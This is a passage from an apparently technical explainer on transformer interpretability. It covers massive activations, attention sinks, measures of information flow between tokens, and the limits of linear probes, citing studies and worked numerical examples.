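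√(3,000² + 4,095 × 1²) ≈ 3,000.7

RMSNorm multiplies every entry by √4,096 and divides it by this length, so each entry is scaled by 64 / 3,000.7, or about 0.0213. The large entry becomes almost exactly 64, and the others shrink to about 0.02. If the large entry had also been 1, the length would have been 64 and RMSNorm would have left every entry at 1. The massive activation therefore makes every other entry about 47 times smaller in the next block's input.

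The large entry itself can't go any higher. No entry of a normalized vector can exceed √d, which is 64 here, because no entry is larger than the length of its vector. Raising the 3,000 to 30,000 would leave the large entry at 64 and shrink the others to about 0.002. (The learned scale that real models apply after normalization changes these figures, but by factors that are the same for every token.)

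The same arithmetic explains why different tokens end up with almost the same vector. Suppose two tokens share the entry of 3,000 but their other entries are unrelated. The cosine of the angle between their vectors would be close to 0 without the shared entry, but with it the cosine is about 9,000,000 / 9,004,095, or 0.9995, where 1 would mean identical directions. Real models often have two or three massive entries instead of one, but these have nearly the same proportions at every affected token, so the vectors still point in nearly the same direction. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosines approaching 1 among such tokens after the block that writes the massive activations, although the vectors had differed before it.

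Shi and colleagues found the same thing in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's vector hardly changes between inputs or from one middle layer to the next. Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so the inputs began with ordinary text, and the similarity must arise inside the model.

The stream still holds its information about the token. The small entries remain in the running sum at their original size, and normalization stops shrinking them once a late block cancels the massive activations. An exact calculation of mutual information would therefore find no loss. Until that cancellation, however, the blocks receive an input in which the token's own content is very faint, so the positions with the model's largest activations give these blocks the weakest signal about the text.

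### Training without massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether language models need massive activations by training models with 7 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and varying how the models normalize their activations. They judged quality by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

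| Normalization | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 520 |
| Sandwich, with query-key normalization | 10.0 | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 153 |

The standard design normalizes only a block's input. Sandwich normalization also normalizes the block's output, which limits how much any one block can add to the residual stream. The query-key version does the same, except that on the input side of attention it normalizes only the queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that squashes each entry separately, so a very large entry no longer shrinks the others or makes the resulting vector nearly constant.

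All three alternatives did at least as well as the standard design, and their largest activations were 7 to 42 times smaller. The level also varied widely for reasons unrelated to normalization. Switching off weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and made perplexity slightly worse (10.4). Counting only predictions made after the first 1,024 tokens of a text raised the largest activation to about 38,000 or 42,000, depending on the maximum text length, and counting only those after the first 2,048 gave about 7,000 or 31,000. Across all these experiments, models with a perplexity of 10.0 or 10.1 had largest activations from 92 to 42,365.

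McClendon and colleagues studied the effect of weight decay more closely and found that the peak level of massive activations during training was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay setting, so quadrupling the setting roughly halved the peak. Because the level depends so much on a training setting, it is a poor guide to how much an activation contributes to the network's computation.

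### Removing them from a trained model

Removing massive activations from a finished model is a different matter, because training has already fitted all the later weights to them. In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in two Llama 2 models to zero at the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the computation run as usual. In LLaMA2-7B, this changed at most four numbers, but perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles went from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%. In LLaMA2-13B, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized activations did no damage.

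They then replaced the massive activations with their average values over 100 other texts. Perplexity stayed at 5.47 and 4.88, and accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points. So whether these activations seem vital or irrelevant depends on the baseline, the value that replaces them.

Owen and colleagues repeated both tests on a wider range of models, this time with the start token that most models expect at the beginning of a text. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia articles for six of these models.

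| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Replacing massive activations with their average was harmless in all six models, but the effect of setting them to zero ranged from catastrophic to barely measurable. The team found no clear indicator of which models zeroing would badly harm. Massive activations that appear suddenly, stay level and then vanish suddenly tended to be more important, with exceptions. One model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations to remove.

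In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) clamped the three dimensions with the largest activations to either zero or the layer's median at every point where a block reads from or writes to the stream. Cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, rose from 3.8 to 8.3 in GPT-2, from 3.4 to 9.2 in Pythia-410m and from 3.2 to 14.1 in Llama-3-8B. Clamping three random dimensions raised it by at most 0.18. The clamped Llama did worse than a model that guessed evenly among the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, which would score about 11.8.

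In Llama-3-8B, clamping also reduced the average share of attention that goes to the first token from 67.5% to 4.9%, which suggests that disrupted attention causes the damage in that model. GPT-2 and Pythia were also badly damaged, but the share did not fall in GPT-2 (54.7% before, 55.0% after) and rose in Pythia, so the massive dimensions must matter in some other way there. Li used only eight text sequences. Clamping a dimension everywhere also removes whatever it holds at ordinary tokens, so these figures overstate the effect of removing the massive activations alone.

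The worked example shows why zeroing can be so disruptive. When the entry of 3,000 is set to zero, the remaining entries reach the next block at size 1 instead of 0.02. Later blocks then receive an ordinary-looking vector at a position where they almost always received the same unusual vector throughout training.

### How a constant can be necessary and carry no information

Many neural networks include bias terms, which are fixed numbers added to a layer's output. In the formula y = wx + b, the bias b is the same for every input x, so it contains no information about x. Deleting it would still make every answer wrong by b. Unit A in the earlier two-unit example acted as a bias.

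Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations play the same role. Their two interventions fit this well, because setting a constant to zero removes it, while setting it to its average changes nothing. A constant has zero entropy, so its mutual information with any message is zero, even when other activations are taken into account. It therefore carries no information flow, even under the broad definition that Venkatesh and colleagues use.

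Real massive activations are not quite constant. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. Both deviations are 5.5% of the average, as expected if the two entries grow and shrink together. In that case normalization removes most of the variation, because it divides out any factor common to the dominant entries. The result with averages confirms that the models make little use of the remaining variation, at least for predicting ordinary text.

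However, that test keeps each massive activation at its original token, so it shows that the exact value doesn't matter but doesn't test whether the location does. In LLaMA2-7B, when a massive activation occurs in the middle of a text, it is at the first full stop or line break. Its location can therefore carry information about the text, which a later block could in principle use, even though the value is constant and adds nothing further.

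### Rival accounts of their purpose

Sun, Canziani and colleagues call massive activations "implicit parameters" because, after normalization, they give later blocks a nearly fixed vector to work with, much as a stored weight would. If massive activations substitute for parameters that the architecture lacks, a model with explicit parameters for the purpose should not develop them. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 with an additional learned key and value in each attention head, and no massive activations formed. But Owen and colleagues found that this change does not prevent massive activations in every model, so a missing bias in attention cannot be the whole explanation.

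Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look at the gradients that training sends backwards through the network. When many later tokens attend to the first token, their gradients all accumulate there. At the input to attention, the team found that the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times larger than the average for other early tokens. RMSNorm weakens a gradient on its way back, roughly in proportion to the size of the vector that it normalized:

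gradient before RMSNorm ≤ g × (gradient after RMSNorm) / rms(x)

Here "before" and "after" refer to the order of the forward pass, g is the largest learned scale, and rms(x) is the length of the vector divided by √d. In the worked example, rms(x) is about 47, so the massive activation makes this limit on the gradient about 47 times smaller than it would be for a vector whose entries all have size 1. On this account, massive activations grow during training because they limit the gradient at the first token.

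To test the idea, they trained models in which another mechanism weakened these gradients by scaling down short value vectors in attention. Massive activations shrank considerably, while the first token still received much of the attention. The same happened when they changed only the gradients, not the forward computation, which is good evidence that gradients help cause massive activations. However, the models they trained had at most 1 billion weights, and the researchers do not rule out other causes.

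McClendon and colleagues removed large entries one at a time in a small model with 51 million weights and found that the gradient followed the size of the whole vector. Removing the largest entry changed that size by only about 5%. The gradient account therefore explains why the first token's vector becomes long, but not why so much of the length ends up in two or three dimensions. It also can't by itself explain why zeroing those dimensions ruins a trained model, since a model computes no gradients when it is only being used. Training may have produced the large values for one reason and then fitted later weights to them for another.

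The third account is that massive activations are a by-product of the standard architecture. Sun, Canziani and colleagues favour this explanation of their origin, though they also describe the activations as implicit parameters. In their view, the design lets large values build up in the stream, and training then makes use of them. Their models trained with other kinds of normalization are strong evidence that language modelling does not require massive activations.

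Vemula (2026) disagrees in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, based on models with 160 and 290 million weights. Vemula split the residual stream into one part for intermediate work and a protected part from which the model reads its answer. If large values arose only because a single stream has to serve both purposes, the protected part should have stayed free of them, but smaller outliers reappeared there. In the larger model, the ratio of the most active dimension to the median one, averaged over tokens, was 7.0, compared with 28.3 in a standard model, and the outlier was more concentrated on the first token. Vemula concludes that the model needs the feature.

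The experiment is evidence against the idea that the double use of the stream causes massive activations. It is weaker evidence that they are necessary, because Vemula also trained a model with query-key normalization that reached a similar perplexity with a ratio of 6.8. In that model, the most active dimension had much smaller values at the first token than elsewhere.

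## Attention weights and the vectors moved between tokens

Attention weights can mislead readers about how information moves between tokens, in much the same way as activation levels. Many researchers have used the weights to trace this movement because attention blocks carry information between token positions. But tokens with massive activations often get most of the attention while adding very little to what other tokens receive.

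### What a head sends from one token to another

An attention head multiplies each token's normalized stream vector x by three weight matrices, which gives the token a query q, a key k and a value v:

q = xW(Q), k = xW(K), v = xW(V)

The attention weight α(i, j) is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The head computes it from i's query and j's key:

α(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √m) / Σ exp(q(i) · k(n) / √m)

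Here m is the number of entries in a key, and the sum runs over every token n that i can attend to. If q · k / √m is 2 for one token and 0 for the other two, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

The values come in only afterwards, in the weighted sum that the head multiplies by its output matrix W(O). Because these operations are linear, one can apply the output matrix to each value first. With f(x) = xW(V)W(O), the head's output at token i is

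α(i, 1) f(x(1)) + α(i, 2) f(x(2)) + …

The vector that moves from token j to token i is therefore α(i, j) f(x(j)), and its length depends on both the attention weight and the transformed value. If the three transformed values in the example have lengths of 0.5, 6 and 6, the vectors that reach token i have lengths of about 0.39, 0.64 and 0.64, so the token with 79% of the attention contributes the shortest vector.

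In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed using this length, ‖α f(x)‖, in place of the weight. They tested it on BERT, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads give a lot of attention to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage and has no content of its own. The separator's contribution was small when measured by length. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69 for separator tokens and −0.06 for ordinary words, so the two factors largely offset each other for separators.

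Rarer words also had longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words through these vectors, and an analysis based on weights alone would miss this.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention regardless of its content. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains why a token with a short value vector suits this role. A head's output can't be longer than the weighted sum of the lengths of its value vectors. If 90% of the attention goes to a value vector of length 0 and the others have length 6, the output has a length of at most 0.6, so the head hardly changes the residual stream at the reading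 token.

Sink values are short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that their median length was between 0.05 and 0.30 times that of a typical value in the same head across the models it examined.

Attention to a token can also depend on its position rather than its content. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), removing the positional signal from the first token cut the attention it received to 3% of the usual amount, but removing the identity of the start token left the attention sink in place.

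Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, recorded both factors in π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and language. The part that plans movements has 18 layers and processes 50 action tokens together. These tokens can attend to one another, to a start token, and to the image and language tokens. The table gives the figures for layer 1, the second layer counting from 0. The last column is the product of the two before it.

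| Tokens | Share of attention | Length of value | Rough product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.780 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Language tokens | 0.112 | 6.19 | 0.69 |
| Image tokens | 0.012 | 12.50 | 0.15 |

The start token gets seven times as much attention as all the language tokens together, but the product of its attention weight and value vector is smaller. It also has a massive activation in the residual stream from this layer onwards, between 1,049 and 3,784 times the median entry. Its value vector can still be short because the head computes it from the normalized stream, so its length depends on the direction of the token's residual vector, not its size.

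The products are only illustrative. Each share is an average over heads and reading tokens, the lengths for language and image tokens are medians, and a product of averages can differ greatly from the average of the products. Suppose one head gives a token all its attention while the token's value has length 0, and another gives it no attention while the value has length 10. The averages are 0.5 and 5, with a product of 2.5, although neither head moves anything from the token. The negative correlation that Kobayashi's team found suggests that products of averages tend to overstate how much heads move from sinks. The figure for language tokens is also uncertain because the vectors from different tokens may point in different directions and partly cancel. The lengths are measured before the values pass through the output matrix, which can stretch or shrink them.

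### Short values that matter and long ones that don't

A short value vector can still affect the output. When Zheng and colleagues set the start token's value to zero in every layer without changing the attention weights, the planned actions changed by a median of 0.238 (root-mean-square difference). Two ordinary runs on the same scene with different random noise differed by about 0.33. But when the researchers replaced the start token's value with the one from a different scene, the median change was at most 0.003. The output depends on the presence of this value and hardly at all on how it varies between scenes, so the value works as a constant bias, like the massive activations in language models.

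Oddly, zeroing the value raised the robot's successful attempts from 107 to 140 out of 250 in one experiment and from 114 to 129 in another. Zheng and colleagues do not determine the cause, and they claim the improvement only for the one trained model they tested.

In one case from the same study, long contributions mattered less than one would expect. The first and last action tokens each add about 1.5 times as much to the attention output as the average action token, measured by vector length after the output matrix is applied. Replacing the directions of their value vectors with those from another scene lowered the success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points. The same replacement at two tokens near the start of the plan lowered it by 25 to 28 points. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the robot carries out only the first five of the 50 actions before planning again, so it never executes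 the last one.

The same attention pattern can also affect the output differently in different models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines models that read both text and images, in which a few image tokens act as sinks. In most of the models with these sinks, the sink tokens received 29–77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3–16% of the output vector's length, and removing their contribution barely changed its direction (cosine of at least 0.98). In Gemma-4, some layers can attend only to a limited stretch of the input and cannot reach the sink in the text. Its image sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, and removing them changed the output's direction substantially (cosines of 0.02–0.67).

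A map of attention weights can't distinguish sinks that do nothing from sinks that broadcast content to other tokens. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) tests for the difference more directly. It keeps the attention weights fixed and replaces the sink's value with zero, with the sink value from another example, or with the value of an ordinary token. If the sink acts as a constant bias, replacing its value with zero should have an effect, but using the sink value from another example should have little or none.

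Attention weights are sometimes a good guide to how information moves. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, trained a transformer with a single head to add up the first three of ten numbers. The head gave a third of its attention to each of those three and none to the rest, which matches the route the information had to take. In small two-layer models, they could also largely recover the content of the token with the highest attention weight from the attention layer's output vector. Heads in large language models have much more varied functions, and many of them put most of their attention on a sink.

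### Adding direction

Length ignores whether the vectors that a head adds together reinforce or oppose one another. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each vector points along the final output o(i):

c(i, j) = o(i) · [α(i, j) f(x(j))] / ‖o(i)‖²

These contributions sum to one, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. Each contribution c also equals the product of the attention weight, the length of f(x(j)) relative to that of the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

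They compared this measure with attention weights and two length-based measures by removing tokens from four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each measure, they zeroed the values of the highest-scoring tokens and recorded how much worse the model predicted text, then did the same for the lowest-scoring tokens. If a measure is good, removing the highest-scoring tokens should harm prediction much more than removing the lowest-scoring ones, which should do little harm. Contribution weights did best at every removal rate, and raw attention weights did worst. The main comparison covers only tokens with ordinary content, leaving out sink tokens because deleting them does disproportionate damage that would skew the comparison.

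Cunningham and Cirone also argue that sinks are less passive than the "no-op" account implies. The first token's value vector tends to point against those of the other tokens, so attention to it can cancel part of what a head has gathered from weakly relevant words. In their account, the sink does this without adding information about its own content. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* also reports slightly negative cosines between the value vectors of sinks and those of other tokens.

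### Tracing routes through the whole network

All these measures apply to a single attention layer. Following information from the input to a prediction requires chaining many layers together, and the choice of measure matters at every step. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) presents a visualization tool that does this using activation levels. It divides the "flow" at each point between a block and the residual stream in proportion to the lengths of their vectors, then divides the attention block's share among tokens by their average attention weights. With attention like that in layer 1 of π0.5, this rule would trace 78% of the attention block's share back to the start token. The diagrams are easy to read, but they show only how large the vectors and attention weights are.

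Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use a more careful rule and treat the network as a graph. The nodes are the residual stream vectors at each token position, one after every attention block and one after every feed-forward block. The edges are the vectors that add up to each node. A node after a feed-forward block has two incoming edges, the stream from before the block and the block's output. A node after an attention block has an edge from its own earlier state and an edge from every token it can attend to. Each edge from a token is made up of the vectors α f(x) from the individual heads.

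If a node y is the sum of vectors z(1), z(2) and so on, the importance of each one depends on how close it is to the total:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / sum of the proximities of all vectors in y

The notation ‖y‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. For example, let y = (5, 1) be the sum of (4, 1) and (1, 0), so ‖y‖₁ = 6. The first vector is at distance 1 from y, so its proximity is 6 − 1 = 5. The second is at distance 5, so its proximity is 6 − 5 = 1. Their importances are 5/6 and 1/6. When no entries have opposite signs, as here, a vector's importance is its share of ‖y‖₁.

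The search then runs backwards:

1. Start at the top of the network, at the final stream vector from which the model predicts the next token.
2. Compute the importance of every edge into that node and keep the edges above a threshold, which ranges from 0.01 to 0.04 in the published examples.
3. Move to the nodes at the other end of those edges and repeat until the search reaches the input.

The small subgraph that remains shows the "routes" for that prediction. The calculation needs only one ordinary run of the model with its activations recorded. It treats the attention weights and the normalization scaling factor as constants so that everything stays a plain sum.

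Ferrando and Voita checked the method on GPT-2 Small with tasks that other researchers had already studied using activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the effect on the output. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The routes consisted largely of the heads that patching had identified, plus several that seemed to be active on any text. These general-purpose heads disappeared from the routes when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar sentences with three different names. On 50 examples, the method took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching.

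They then applied it to Llama 2 7B, where patching every connection would be slow. Heads that attend to the previous token and heads that join the pieces of a split word were among the most important in their layers. Other heads mattered mainly for computer code, arithmetic or languages other than English.

At the first full stop in a text, nearly every block between the first few layers and the last few had an importance close to zero. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear at this token, among other places, and make up most of the stream's total size there. A block could therefore add as much as it does elsewhere and still receive a much lower score, so the low scores may partly reflect the size of the stream rather than blocks adding little.

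### What a decomposition of sums leaves out

Cancellation is hard to represent with any of these measures. For example, if a node is the sum of the vectors (10, 0), (−10, 0) and (1, 1), the first two cancel and the node equals (1, 1).

| Vector | Length | Contribution weight | Importance in Information Flow Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| (−10, 0) | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

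By length, the two opposing vectors rank far above the third. Contribution weights show that the two oppose each other. Information Flow Routes gives them no importance and would drop both, and everything behind them, from the graph. That reasonably describes the sum, since together they add nothing to it. But removing only the second vector would change the total from (1, 1) to (11, 1), so the network does depend on it. If the second vector is there to erase the first, the graph omits that step.

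The importance score also doesn't account for how later blocks use the sum. Suppose a node is the sum of (5, 0) and (0, 1), with importances of 5/6 and 1/6. If the next block reads only the second entry, everything it takes from this node comes from the vector with the lower score. In a real layer, where the sum has hundreds of smaller vectors, such a vector could easily fall below the threshold. Even at the start, the search uses the whole final stream vector rather than only the part that makes the predicted word more likely.

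A token can also affect the output by changing where a head attends, through the queries and keys, even if the head doesn't move that token's value vector. The W neuron in the gating example from the pruning study worked this way. Information Flow Routes holds the attention weights constant, so it shows what a head copied from the tokens it attended to, but not why it attended to them.

These gaps mean the routes are hypotheses about what the network uses. Ferrando and Voita present the absence of interventions as an advantage because their method avoids the problem of later components compensating for a removed one and doesn't depend on choosing a suitable comparison sentence. Both points are fair, but the only causal support for the routes is their agreement with earlier patching results on two tasks. Testing a particular route requires cutting it in a running model, for instance by blocking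 one token's attention to another (attention knockout). Graphs based on gradients partly account for what later layers respond to.

### Did a feature travel, or did a later layer compute it again?

Suppose researchers find the same feature, say "this text is about law", in the residual stream at layer 5 and again at layer 10. The activations at these two layers don't show whether the feature stayed in the stream throughout, or whether one block deleted it at layer 7 and another recomputed it at layer 9.

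Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, propose a test. They take features from a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite each stream vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, many of which match recognizable concepts. Then they fit a linear map T, with a constant b, that predicts the stream at a later layer from the stream k layers earlier at the same token:

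predicted v(l + k) = T v(l) + b

For a feature with direction d, they compare d · v(l + k) with the same product for the predicted vector. The score is R², the fraction of the variation the prediction accounts for. If a linear map predicts the feature almost perfectly, they conclude that the stream transported it, because blocks compute their outputs nonlinearly. If the prediction fails, they conclude that later blocks synthesized it.

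They tested this on Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, using activations from 250,000 tokens. At layer 10, many features had an R² above 0.95 when the earlier layer was one or four layers back. Scores fell as the distance grew and were generally lower for deeper target layers. This fits the earlier suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that later layers delete old information to make room. Layer 21 was an unexplained exception, where prediction was worst from ten layers back and improved from further away.

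The number of dimensions that take part in linear transport declined similarly. For target layer 10, the estimate was 2,198 over one layer, 1,453 over seven and 1,291 over ten.

They also replaced the real stream vector with the predicted one at five of the 256 positions in each text, then ran the remaining layers. At distances under five layers, this did less than 1.2% as much damage to the model's predictions as setting those vectors to zero. At ten layers, it did 7.1% as much. The predicted vectors therefore preserve most of the information that later layers use.

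A high R² is still weaker evidence of travel than the word "transported" implies. As Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge, the map can't distinguish a feature that was already present from one that later layers built as a linear combination of others, so the method undercounts new features. It also can't show that one block deleted a feature and another restored it, if the feature's final strength is roughly a linear function of the earlier stream. Replacing the original vector with the predicted one doesn't settle this, because it tests whether the prediction is accurate enough for the model to use, not how the original vector came about. Recording what each block in between writes along the direction d would reveal a deletion followed by a restoration.

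The published test also tries to predict each token's features only from the earlier stream at the same token. A feature that an attention head brought in from another token would therefore be difficult to predict, and the test would count it as newly synthesized even if the head had copied it unchanged.

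## What can be decoded from activations and what the network uses

A network can hold information about a property of its input without using it. Vector lengths and attention weights don't show what information an activation holds, so researchers usually find out by training a probe, the kind of small classifier that the pruning study used to estimate mutual information. If the probe can recover the property from the activations, the property is decodable. Testing whether the network uses the property requires an intervention.

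### Training and checking a probe

To build a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations at one point, and label each recording with the property of interest. They then train a small model to predict the label from the activation vector and test it on new inputs. The network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes one score per label,

score(label) = a(label) · h + b(label)

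and picks the label with the highest score. Here h is the recorded vector, and the probe learns a and b. A more flexible probe has a hidden layer of its own.

A probe's high accuracy can be misleading. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. They trained probes to recover each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time. But many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can memorize its tag.

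Their control task measures how much a probe can memorize. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
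|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and over 20 points on the random ones. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

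*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes control tasks for assuming that accuracy on random labels comes only from the probe. Each word's random label depends on the word's identity, which the activations contain, so the accuracy partly reflects the activations too.

Researchers also compare a trained network with one whose weights are random. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy from the activations of a version of BERT with random weights. That network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the words of the review. Only the additional accuracy a probe achieves on the trained network can be attributed to training.

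A good control accounts for the shortcuts a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at early positions, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

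Passing such tests makes it more likely that the activations encode the property, but still doesn't show that the network uses it.

### An easy feature and a hard one

A feature can account for most of the variation in a layer without being the most important one. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this with small networks that received 32 binary inputs and computed two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. Each feature had its own output, and the networks got both right on every test example.

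To measure how strongly the last hidden layer represented a feature, they predicted the activations from the feature's value by linear regression, the reverse of what a probe does:

R² = 1 − (mean squared prediction error) / (total variance of the activations)

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

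This gap doesn't necessarily affect the output. For a feature with two equally common values, the variance explained grows with the square of the distance between the average activations for those values. Ten times the variance therefore means only about three times the distance, and the final layer can compensate with larger weights for the weaker feature.

An intervention confirmed that the network used both features. For each feature, the team took the difference between the predicted activations with the feature present and absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that vector. On every test input, they could flip the network's answer about either feature without changing its answer about the other, unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change.

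One of the two causes found for the gap is the order in which the network learns the features. It learns the easy feature almost at once, and the variance that feature explains keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The other cause is that a nonlinear feature can have several representations that are not equivalent. Take the XOR of X and Y. A network could compute "X or Y" and "X and Y", then check that the first is true and the second false. It could also compute "X without Y" and "Y without X", then check whether either is true. The first pair of values is the same for X = 1, Y = 0 as for X = 0, Y = 1, while the second pair is the same whether both inputs are 0 or both are 1. Each pair therefore loses information the other keeps, so no transformation can convert one into the other. By contrast, all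 the simple ways to represent a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation.

A regression on the final value of the hard feature misses variance that belongs to these intermediate steps. A second regression, on every possible pattern of the four relevant inputs, included that variance. A large gap still remained when the network learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network learned the hard feature first. Both causes were therefore needed to explain the gap.

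The bias distorts principal component analysis, which finds the directions, called components, in which activations vary most. Researchers often plot only the first two components. In one of these networks, the plot showed two clean clusters, defined entirely by the easy feature. When the team kept only those two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. It stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Someone looking at the plot could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the network computes only the easy feature. Lampinen and his co-authors expect sparse autoencoders to have a similar bias, because training them to minimize squared error favours features with high variance.

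However, simple features do not always explain the most variance in activations. In image networks with residual connections, shape sometimes explained more variance than colour, although the networks learned colour more easily. Rarer features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, even when the network computed both perfectly.

Ignoring variance would not solve the problem either. Lampinen and colleagues note in the follow-up that the network has only two outputs, so at most two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect its answers. A probe might easily decode something from variation in the other dimensions, even though that variation doesn't affect the answers.

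### Computing with encrypted values

A system can also use information that no simple probe would find. The clearest example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

A toy version uses a secret odd number, say 101. It encrypts a bit m as m + 2r + 101q, where r and q are random whole numbers and r is small. With r = 3 and q = 7, a 1 becomes 714. With r = 2 and q = 5, a 0 becomes 509. To decrypt, the holder of the secret number divides by 101 and checks the remainder, which is odd if the bit was 1 and even if it was 0. The remainder is 7 for 714 and 4 for 509.

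Adding the encrypted numbers gives 1,223. Its remainder is 11, which is odd, so the result decrypts to 1, the value of 1 XOR 0. Multiplying them gives 363,426. Its remainder is 28, which is even, so the result decrypts to 0, the value of 1 AND 0. Real schemes use far larger numbers and can carry out any algebraic calculation this way. Every intermediate result is encrypted, but decrypts to the result of the corresponding step in the ordinary calculation.

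This proves that a system can compute systematically with features that can't be decoded in any straightforward way, but not that neural networks do so. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a feature is absent or unused. Lampinen and colleagues note that such computation is generally too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar limits may lead networks to use simpler formats.

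### Removing what a probe can decode

The more common problem is that a probe can decode a property the network may not use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties by removing them from its final activations. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions.

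| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Part of speech clearly matters for BERT's predictions. The start of a phrase could be decoded with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing it did not harm prediction. BERT may have used this information in earlier layers but not at the final layer. The last row shows why the random comparison is necessary. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing any 738 of them ruins prediction.

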